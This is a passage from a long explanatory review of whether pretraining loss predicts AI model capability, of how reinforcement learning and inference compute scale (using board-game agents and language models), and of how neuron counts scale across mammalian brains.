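His most striking example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it upgraded to the model at about 0.76.

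These losses are easier to interpret as probabilities. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a typical (geometric-mean) probability of 37%. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%, and 0.76 to 47%. All the progress from the first ChatGPT to models that produce new mathematics corresponds to a rise of ten percentage points in this average, which includes many routine tokens.

Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities, mostly in latent form, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw them out. On this view, loss is the best single measure of what a model could do if someone worked out how to draw it out. He also argues that loss will stay informative longer than benchmarks. GPT-4 scored near the maximum on the tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and those two models would score close to zero on modern tests.

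Pachocki's admission that these levels were not foreseeable matters a good deal for the second premise, because loss can rank models by general strength without indicating what the stronger one will do. The evidence for thresholds is also thin. He matched abilities to losses after the fact, at one company and on one test text, with only a few models near each level. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematical leap was real but doubts that the lower loss must have caused it, since everything about these models was improving at the same time. A better test would compare two models with the same post-training and losses on either side of 0.76.

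Pachocki lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure of capability. He says that it is difficult to compare across developers, doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and misses progress made outside pretraining. His main example of such progress is written reasoning, which drastically improves a model's abilities without reducing its loss.

Finally, he expects progress in loss to look slower as losses approach the unknown floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability. The floor also affects how much compute it takes to reach the next level. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and the published curve is consistent with a floor of either 0.40 or 0.60. At a scaling exponent of 0.15, getting to 0.70 means removing 17% of the reducible loss and takes 3.4 times the compute if the floor is 0.40, but means removing 38% and takes 24 times the compute if it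 is 0.60.

### Equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan replied on 4 December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve and capability scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many benchmarks into one number.

The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, places models and benchmarks on one scale even when some models have taken only some of the tests. In its standard form, the chance that a model of ability θ succeeds on a test of difficulty d is

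p = 1/(1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

where s sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The statistician finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results together. Anthropic's version gives results close to the public one. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on AECI and 147 on the ECI that Epoch AI publishes.

The figures for OpenAI's models, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), make Kaplan's main point:

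| Model | Pretraining loss (OpenAI's code) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason in writing before they answer. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

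Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have losses of about 0.279 on Anthropic's test text, and they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The company's later models look much better for the second premise:

| Model, all from 2026 | Pretraining loss (Anthropic's text) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
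| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Ranking these seven models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by score, except for the August model. It scores 1.6 points below Opus 5.5, a small gap given that the uncertainty ranges on Epoch AI's public scores are often at least three points wide. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, the later models generally also had better post-training, so the matching order doesn't show how much of the gain came from lower loss.

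Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

The evidence against loss setting an upper bound on capability is strong. At a loss of about 0.90, scores rose from 127 to 149 without a plateau. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and the versions of GPT-5.2 that Epoch AI tested score between 152 and 155 on its public index. Pachocki could answer that the ability was already latent in the pretrained model, and that o1 and o3 only brought it out. That may be true, and it would mean that each level of loss has a ceiling. But forecasters can't use such a ceiling to predict where scores will stop until someone can measure a model's latent ability before it is drawn out.

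The lower bound on ability at each loss needs more care. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had comparatively little reinforcement learning, so the difference between them is a rough measure of the effect of lower loss alone, 10 points for a drop of 0.028. If a straight line through those two models marked the minimum ability at each loss, a model at 0.761 should score at least 178. GPT-6.2 Astra, at that loss, scores 176.4, about the same, even though it has had the kind of training that added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. Reinforcement learning almost certainly still helps, so the true minimum at 0.761 must be well below 178, and the line must flatten as loss falls. Two models are not enough to show where the minimum lies, and nobody has released a weak model at 0.76 that would help to find it.

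A given loss does not guarantee a minimum level of capability in every model. A model trained mostly on code could have an excellent loss on a code test and be poor at everything else. A pretrained model with no further training also does badly on tests that require it to follow instructions, whatever its loss. Kaplan's claim fits general-purpose models that a competent laboratory has finished training, which are also the models in the tables.

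Capability and loss have also started improving faster at different times. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that growth in its capability index nearly doubled from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss hardly moved for most of the period that followed. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since the start of the year, but that the index had not sped up to match, 机器之心 reported.

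The second comparison is weaker than it looks because neither scale has natural units. A ten-point gain on the index may not represent the same amount of progress at 130 as at 170, and Pachocki expects a small drop in loss near the floor to matter more than a large drop far above it. The models with equal loss are still the clearest evidence against the second premise, because the choice of units doesn't affect that comparison.

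### Comparing losses between laboratories

OpenAI's losses are around 0.8 and Anthropic's around 0.24, but these values can't be compared directly because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves.

Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text, instead of the number of tokens, removes the tokenizer's effect. For example, if one tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and another averages 4.4, two equally good models would have losses of 0.80 and 0.88 nats per token, but both losses would be 0.29 bits per byte.

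The same problem can arise within one company's curve. According to Mowshowitz, some readers worried that OpenAI hadn't corrected for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens covered 2% more text on average, the loss of a model as good as GPT-4 would rise from 0.91 to 0.928. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be a 2.6% improvement, rather than the 0.7% calculated from the published figures. The second premise would still fail after a correction of that size, because o1 and o3 would still have the same loss as GPT-4o and much higher scores.

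Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison of loss between companies. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and got a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said this was in the same range as the loss of the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so their losses can be compared directly. Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's test text a special case and proposed using bits per byte and new test texts for comparisons between other companies.

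Comparing models' loss on the same text with the same tokenizer still doesn't control for training data, the factor that mattered most in the experiments of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. If OpenAI trained on other parts of its own codebase, its models would be more familiar with the company's style than Microsoft's models would be, and a tie in loss on OpenAI's code could mean that Microsoft's model is stronger elsewhere. Similarly, Pachocki says he left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off his curve because their training text makes their loss on code a poor guide to their general ability. Testing on several different kinds of text would give a fairer comparison, but it would lose the single number that makes loss attractive.

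Comparisons would become even less reliable if companies agreed to limits based on loss. A developer could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by adding a second training objective. Kaplan argues that this would cost almost nothing, because no customer pays for a low loss. To look weaker on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. A lower bound on capability inferred from the raised loss would still hold, but it would be further below the model's true capability.

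## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on answering

Compute used after pretraining can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, which is how o1 and o3 could outscore GPT-4o at almost the same loss. This compute goes into reinforcement learning, which is done once, or into longer work on each answer, which is repeated at every use. Games are the easiest place to check whether this compute raises ability as regularly as pretraining compute lowers loss, because a network can learn a game by reinforcement alone and its playing strength is easy to measure.

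### Playing strength

Most of this work uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games without human examples. The network suggests moves, a tree search looks ahead to find better ones, and the network trains to match what the search found. Over many games against itself, it goes from random to expert play.

Researchers measure the result in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If a win counts 1 and a draw ½, a player rated R_A can expect this score against a player rated R_B:

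E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, rewrite this using a strength P, defined by R = 400 × log₁₀ P, so that the expected score becomes P_A/(P_A + P_B). If strength grows as a power of network size, P ∝ N^α, every tenfold increase in size adds 400α Elo points. A straight line on a plot of Elo against the logarithm of size therefore means that strength follows a power law in size.

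They trained agents on Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to line up pieces, and had 1,326 and 714 agents play each other. The exponent α was 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. That is close enough to 1 that Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, uses a simpler relation, which he also extends to brains:

P_A/(P_A + P_B) ≈ N_A/(N_A + N_B)

Suppose network A has 40,000 parameters and network B has 10,000, and both are fully trained. If playing strength were proportional to parameter count, A would score 80% of the points, a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 4 = 241 Elo. With the measured exponent of 0.88, A is 4^0.88 = 3.4 times as strong as B, so it scores 77% and leads by 212 Elo. The compute measurements give nearly the same lead. The best network size grew as C^0.62, where C is compute, so a network four times as large is the best size at about 9.4 times the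 compute. Strength grew as C^0.55, so 9.4 times the compute gives a lead of 214 Elo.

The relation breaks down once agents approach perfect play, where adding parameters can no longer improve play. It describes playing strength rather than loss, and the networks' loss on positions labelled by a game-solving program was a poor predictor of how strength would scale.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, had earlier found a much steeper line in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points, and each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Fits to the small boards predicted the results on the larger ones, with errors that shrank quickly as Jones added boards to the fit.

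Single-player games have no opponent to rate an agent against, so Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, ran every pair of agents on the same 1,024 levels and counted a win for whichever scored higher. The games were Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. The last column below follows from the Elo formula.

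| Game | How the networks grew | Elo points from 10 times the compute | Expected score against the agent with less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Depth and width | about 500 | 95% |
| Connect Four, Pentago | Width only | 220 | 78% |
| Starpilot | Width only | 241 | 80% |
| Craftax | Width only | 224 | 78% |

Zheng and colleagues fitted their lines to budgets of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the forecasts were about 40 points too high or too low. At 10¹⁹, a hundred times beyond the fitted range, both were still fairly accurate, at about 80 points too high, which is roughly the gain from doubling the compute. The average game score, the usual measure in this field, extrapolated badly in Starpilot and did not fit a line in Craftax. As with exact-match scores in language models, whether performance grew predictably depended on the measure.

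### When larger networks play worse

The scaling laws for games can also fail outright. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros trained agents on Checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits. Strength rose with network size as before, then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings.

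The proposed explanation is based on how often each position occurs. Connect Four games branch out from one opening, so early positions are the most common, and the networks learned common positions best, consistent with the skills theory of scaling. Checkers and Oware games converge on fairly few endings, which makes some unimportant late positions very common. In these games, the larger networks got better at those endings and worse at the early positions that decide the game.

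Craftax showed a smaller reversal, in which a larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and won again at 10¹⁵. Around the middle budget, the agents were switching from fighting, which earns some reward, to entering a dungeon, which earns more. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an agent swapping one skill for another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network gained more from the extra practice it got for the same compute. They doubt that any single scaling law covers all reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the text stays the same as the model improves, whereas an agent's own behaviour determines what it learns from next.

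### A curve with a ceiling

For language models, the usual score is the pass rate, the share of attempts at a set of problems that succeed. It cannot exceed 100%, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

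Well past C_mid, this formula behaves like a power law that rises toward a ceiling, much as a loss curve falls toward a floor. But fitting a power law directly overestimated the ceiling. The team's longest run levelled off near a pass rate of 0.65. A power law fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 1.0, and leaving out everything before 5,000 hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times.

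The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a transformer with 8 billion parameters learning to solve maths problems. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the results over the next 50,000. On a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

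These extrapolations are short, covering two to three times the fitted compute, and they forecast the rest of a run from its early part, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 came from separate, far smaller models. Forecasting is also easier near a ceiling. Suppose the pass rate starts at 0.25 with a ceiling of 0.65, C_mid is 10,000 hours and B is 1. The pass rate is 0.58 at 50,000 hours and 0.61 at 100,000, so a forecast of no change between those points would miss by only three percentage points. Still, the power law's failure shows that the choice of curve mattered.

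The ceiling depends on details that would hardly matter in pretraining. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with one common recipe, but made little difference in the team's finished recipe. Some methods became unstable, including the starting recipe, which broke down beyond about 3,500 GPU-hours. Small batches performed better early on and then fell behind. A laboratory comparing recipes on short runs could therefore choose the wrong one, and the smooth curves describe recipes that survived this selection.

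### Later tests

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a straight line in the logarithm of compute did about as well as the S-shaped curve. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. The Berkeley team then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. A model trained on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Nobody could have told from the first 200 steps whether a model would level off. Forecasts were reliable for maths and the average score, but less so for coding and planning, which were further from the training problems.

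The team derived both formulas by assuming that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a language model picks each strategy it already has. Over a short range, both formulas approximate the same process, which explains why either can fit but gives no reason to trust one far outside that range.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how pretraining affects reinforcement learning. Chess let them train language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on human games and then reward them for solving puzzles. At a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the final puzzle score well. Models pretrained for longer also gained more from each increase in reinforcement learning, and this rate of gain rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.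 The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text.

This supports a limited version of the claim that loss predicts capability. Loss and reinforcement-learning compute together predict the score when the design, the training text and the post-training recipe are fixed. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

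There is less public evidence at commercial scale. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows pass rates rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, including on problems outside the training set. Meta reports steps rather than FLOP, so outsiders cannot compare the slope with other developers' results.

### One attempt or a thousand

A developer who doesn't want to train further can let the model try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in N attempts with probability

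1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. The failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the failure rate over a set of problems falls much more slowly because the hard ones remain. If the share of problems with a per-attempt success rate below p is proportional to p^b, then the share still unsolved after N attempts falls roughly as N^(−b), a power law. Neumann and Gros cite a 2025 proposal by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues along these lines.

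Making many attempts at a problem helps only when something, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can pick out the right answer. In those cases, this method competes directly with reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a common finding that models trained with reinforcement learning do better when each model gets a few attempts, while the base models they started from often catch up when each gets many. On that view, reinforcement learning makes rare successes reliable without adding much new ability.

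Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning raises the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Cheng, Huang and colleagues most often found that training raised success on one attempt and lowered it over 1,024, especially in maths. This can happen when training improves the model on some problems and worsens it on others. For example, if a base model solves every problem 1% of the time, 1,024 attempts will solve nearly all of them. If training then raises the success rate to 60% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, average success on one attempt rises from 1% to 30%, but 1,024 attempts solve only half the set. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024. In Shen's chess models, reinforcement learning barely changed success over 16 attempts except in the smallest model,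 and more pretraining was often a better way to raise it. Meta reports that success over 16 attempts rose along with success on one.

The number of attempts also matters during training, when the model generates its own examples. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best number of attempts per problem grew with the compute budget, then levelled off at a point that depended on the base model, the number of problems and their difficulty. In the main tests, 512 attempts per problem did better than 2,048 even at the largest budgets.

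### Training compute against answering compute

Jones measured how training compute trades off against search in AlphaZero agents that play Hex. An agent can search more positions before each move, which makes it stronger without further training. On a 9×9 board, an agent with ten times the training compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength, until the search was down to a single position.

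*How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, gives the best-known estimate for language models. It starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting the model reason 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this estimate, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. The estimate also fits the comparison between o1 and o3, since o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning and matched o1's score with about a third of the tokens.

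Ord accepts that reinforcement learning had improved models for little extra compute, because it started from almost nothing. For example, DeepSeek spent 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero as on pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. This advantage ends when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, which xAI's charts suggested had happened with Grok 4.

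By Ord's rates, ten times the reinforcement learning is worth roughly three times the reasoning tokens. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the tenfold increase raises total training compute by 9%. That takes less compute overall than tripling the reasoning tokens if answering was already using at least about a twentieth as much compute as training. Once reinforcement learning and pretraining use equal compute, the same tenfold increase multiplies training compute by 5.5, and it saves compute overall only if answering was already using more than about 2.25 times as much as training. Some developers may be past that point, since Ord notes that the leading ones already spend more on running their models than on training them. Each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the answering compute needed to break even by about ten.

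Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute. The estimate also assumes that 100 times the pretraining compute is worth 1,000 times the answering compute, for which he cites Jones and Epoch AI. But by Jones's figure, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth 15 times the answering compute, so a hundredfold increase is worth only 225 times. Squaring that, as Ord does to convert answering compute to reinforcement learning compute, gives about 50,000. That much compute would still be unaffordable, but the twentyfold gap between the two results is a fair indication of how loose the estimate is. Jones also measured his rate in Hex, and it may not hold for language models.

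Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes two main points in reply to Ord. First, the data are thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord had to read slopes from a handful of points. Second, training recipes improve. In Khatri's experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning often takes less compute than further reinforcement learning to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, but adds that reinforcement learning also lets models solve tasks that no amount of reasoning would have solved before.

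The cost of longer reasoning also falls quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. Because GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, the cost fell roughly threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use. Training can also shorten the reasoning. Meta penalized Muse Spark for long thinking, and on some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then cut its reasoning to far fewer tokens, and then lengthened it again as it improved further.

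Shen's results suggest a stronger objection. If longer pretraining steepens the returns to reinforcement learning, there is no single exchange rate. Ord's main data come from o1 and o3, whose pretraining losses are almost identical, so his factor of 10,000 describes reinforcement learning on top of one level of pretraining. The same compute applied to a better base model might produce a larger gain.

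Ord also suggested that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. That now looks too pessimistic, because OpenAI's loss and capability scores both improved in 2026. His narrower claim about reinforcement learning still stands, because the later models changed in both respects and OpenAI has not published a curve that separates them.

### Comparisons across architectures

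A test of the slope would need two different architectures with the same pretraining and reinforcement learning, and none of these studies has that. The closest is Khatri's comparison of the 8-billion-parameter dense transformer with a mixture of experts that has 17 billion active parameters. The same formula fitted both, and the mixture of experts passed the dense model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. But it was also a larger model with different pretraining, so the gain can't be attributed to its sparse design.

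The other comparisons involve even more differences. After Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two transformers, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same maths problems, one improved on many other tasks where the other got worse. Models of the same broad family can therefore respond differently to the same training, most likely because of their earlier training. Shen's chess models all share one design, and the *IsoCompute Playbook* compares three dense transformers.

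The Starpilot agents used a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, and the Craftax agents used one with an LSTM added. The slopes for the two games are within 8% of each other, but no one trained both networks on the same game. Hex has more than twice the slope of Connect Four, and Neumann and Gros could not say why. They suggest the difference could come from either the games themselves or the networks, since Jones made the Hex networks deeper as well as wider.

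Architecture should matter more for the compute spent on answering. Ord found that chains of reasoning became about 30 times longer in the move to an early reasoning model. A transformer needs up to 900 times as many attention operations for a chain 30 times longer. A recurrent network needs only 30 times as many operations, but has to fit its reasoning so far into a fixed-size state. None of this work tests whether its scores would rise as steeply as a transformer's with longer reasoning.

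## How brains scale with neuron number

Gros took his rule that a game-playing network's strength is roughly proportional to its parameter count and extended it to animal brains. Such a rule requires reliable neuron counts and an ability that rises regularly with them. The counts have improved a great deal since 2005, although estimates for whales still differ by a factor of four or more. The link between neuron number and ability is much less settled.

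Most of the argument concerns the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of a mammal's brain. It handles perception, planning and, in people, language. The cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back, coordinates movement and contains most of the brain's neurons.

### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Neuron density varies widely across the brain, so it is hard to estimate the total number of neurons from a few thin slices. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the isotropic fractionator, a method that avoids this problem by destroying the brain's structure before counting the neurons.

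*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes how to count a brain's neurons. The team cuts the brain into pieces, weighs them and grinds each piece in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. A dye that binds to DNA makes the nuclei visible, and shaking spreads them evenly through a known volume of liquid. The team counts the nuclei in four tiny samples and scales the count up to the full volume. An antibody then labels NeuN, a protein that most neurons have in their nuclei and other cells lack. The team checks at least 500 nuclei and uses the share that are labelled as the proportion of neurons.

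If one piece of tissue yields 20 millilitres of suspension and the samples average 100 nuclei per 100 nanolitres, the suspension holds a million nuclei per millilitre, so the piece contained 20 million cells. If 15% of the nuclei carry the label, 3 million of those cells were neurons.

The older method, stereology, counts cells inside small frames on thin slices and multiplies their density by the tissue's volume. Stereology and the fractionator agree in side-by-side tests when researchers sample enough tissue. The fractionator destroys the tissue, so researchers can't re-examine it, and it misses the few kinds of neuron that lack NeuN. According to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, those neurons are too rare to affect totals for large brain structures.

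### Two rules for the cortex

Herculano-Houzel's group relates the mass M of a brain structure to its number of neurons N with a power law, M = k × N^b. If b is 1, doubling the neurons doubles the mass. If b is above 1, mass grows faster than neuron number, and the average tissue mass per neuron, M/N, grows as N^(b−1). In practice, this means the neurons, including all their branches, get larger.

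Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, fitted this law to 41 species from six groups of mammals. For the cortex, b was 1.09 in primates and 1.69 in the other five groups. A cortex with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 12 times as heavy in primates and about 49 times as heavy in the other groups.

Rodents, hoofed animals, insect-eaters and the elephant's relatives all share one rule for the cortex, and only primates depart from it, though the researchers had first expected each order of mammals to have its own rule. In the cerebellum, both primates and insect-eaters depart from the common rule, and in the rest of the brain only the hoofed animals do. Cells other than neurons, mostly supporting cells called glia, follow a single rule in every group of mammals, with an exponent of about 1.02, so their density hardly changes with brain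 size.

*Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference between the rules. The juvenile giraffe in the study had 1.7 billion neurons in a cortex of 390 g, while a rhesus monkey has the same number in about 70 g. The table compares these animals with others, with neurons per gram calculated from the first two columns.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex | Cortical neurons per gram of brain |
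|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | 11 million |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 8–9 billion (estimate) | 15 million |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion | 14 million |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion | 1.2 million |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 1.2 million |
| Giraffe (juvenile) | 528 g | 1.7 billion | 3 million |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion | 18 million |

The total number of neurons in the human brain fits the primate rule well. The whole-brain equation that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use gives about 81 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1,509 g, and the measured average for four men's brains of that mean weight was 86 billion. The primate fit included the human data, so this agreement is not an independent test of the equation. The cortex fits less well, because their primate equation predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a human-sized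 brain, about 50% more than the 16.3 billion that people have. A hoofed animal with a brain of the same size would have only about 2 billion. People therefore have many cortical neurons because they are primates with big brains, although they have fewer than the primate equation predicts.

Individual species can deviate from the scaling rules. The raccoon has about twice as many cortical neurons as expected for the size of its cortex, and the brown bear has only about a quarter of the expected number. Among the carnivores in the *Dogs* study, dogs had the most cortical neurons but not the largest brains.

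### How well anyone knows the human number

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) reconstructed the four counts, which run from 79 to 95 billion. He calculated a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. Lent's group later used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found 62 to 72 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals barely touch, and Goriely found that age, sex and brain weight did not satisfactorily explain the difference.

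Counts for the human cortex alone vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion neurons, and in each study some people had about twice as many as others.

An error of this size is too small to explain the contrast between primates and other mammals, since a human has three times the cortical neurons of an elephant in a cortex less than half the size. It matters more when comparing humans with gorillas, because humans have only about twice as many cortical neurons. In the lowest of the three studies, the human range starts at 7.2 billion, below the estimate for a gorilla. Some of that spread is surely counting error, but if any of it reflects real differences between people, cortical neuron number can't be the only thing that separates a human mind from a gorilla's.

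### Elephants and the neurons that count

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion in one African elephant, but 251 billion of them (97.5%) were in the cerebellum.

Before this count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum tracked cognitive ability best. By that measure, elephants would far outrank humans. The elephant study concluded instead that the human advantage lies in the cortex, and suggested that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons process signals from the trunk or the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. This is a reasonable guess, but the team made it after seeing the result, and it still needs a separate test.

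Data from most mammals can't distinguish the two versions, because most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, so the two counts rise together. The known exceptions are the elephant, with 45 cerebellar neurons per cortical neuron, the brown bear, with 37, and the minke whale, with 17. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues treat only the cerebellar neurons beyond four per cortical neuron as irrelevant to cognition. By that count, the elephant has 28 billion relevant neurons (5.6 billion cortical neurons × 5) and a person has about 85 billion, which gives the same ranking as cortical neurons alone.

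The comparison should still include the cerebellum, which contains about 80% of human neurons. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (Magielse, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that the cerebellum contributes to working memory, decision-making and social understanding, and describes how it expanded together with the cortex in primates. If the two work as one system, the number of cortical neurons may be a proxy for the size of the whole system.

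### Whales

Whales have the largest brains of any animal, and different counting methods give very different numbers of neurons for them. In 2007 Nina Eriksen and Bente Pakkenberg used stereology to estimate 12.8 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) reported in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, had over 37 billion, more than any other mammal studied by then, including humans.

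Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, estimated an even higher count for the killer whale, about 43 billion neurons. They measured the density of neurons at four sites in the cortex and multiplied it by the volume of grey matter, where most neurons lie. Their killer whale had 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre, and grey matter made up 44% of its 6,215 g brain.

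Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the minke whale figure by dissolving the right half of one animal's brain and counting the neurons. Doubling the count for the cortex gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier estimate and close to the 3.4 billion that the shared non-primate rule predicts. Applying the rule for hoofed animals to other species, they estimated that the killer whale has 4.7 billion cortical neurons.

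They blame the high figures on too little sampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg had examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, on average less than one per frame. That can't be the whole explanation, because with frames placed at random, a count of 215 has a random error of about 7% in either direction. Uneven density doesn't explain it either, since the old estimate implies about 11,300 neurons per milligram of grey matter and the densest piece in the new study had 4,510.

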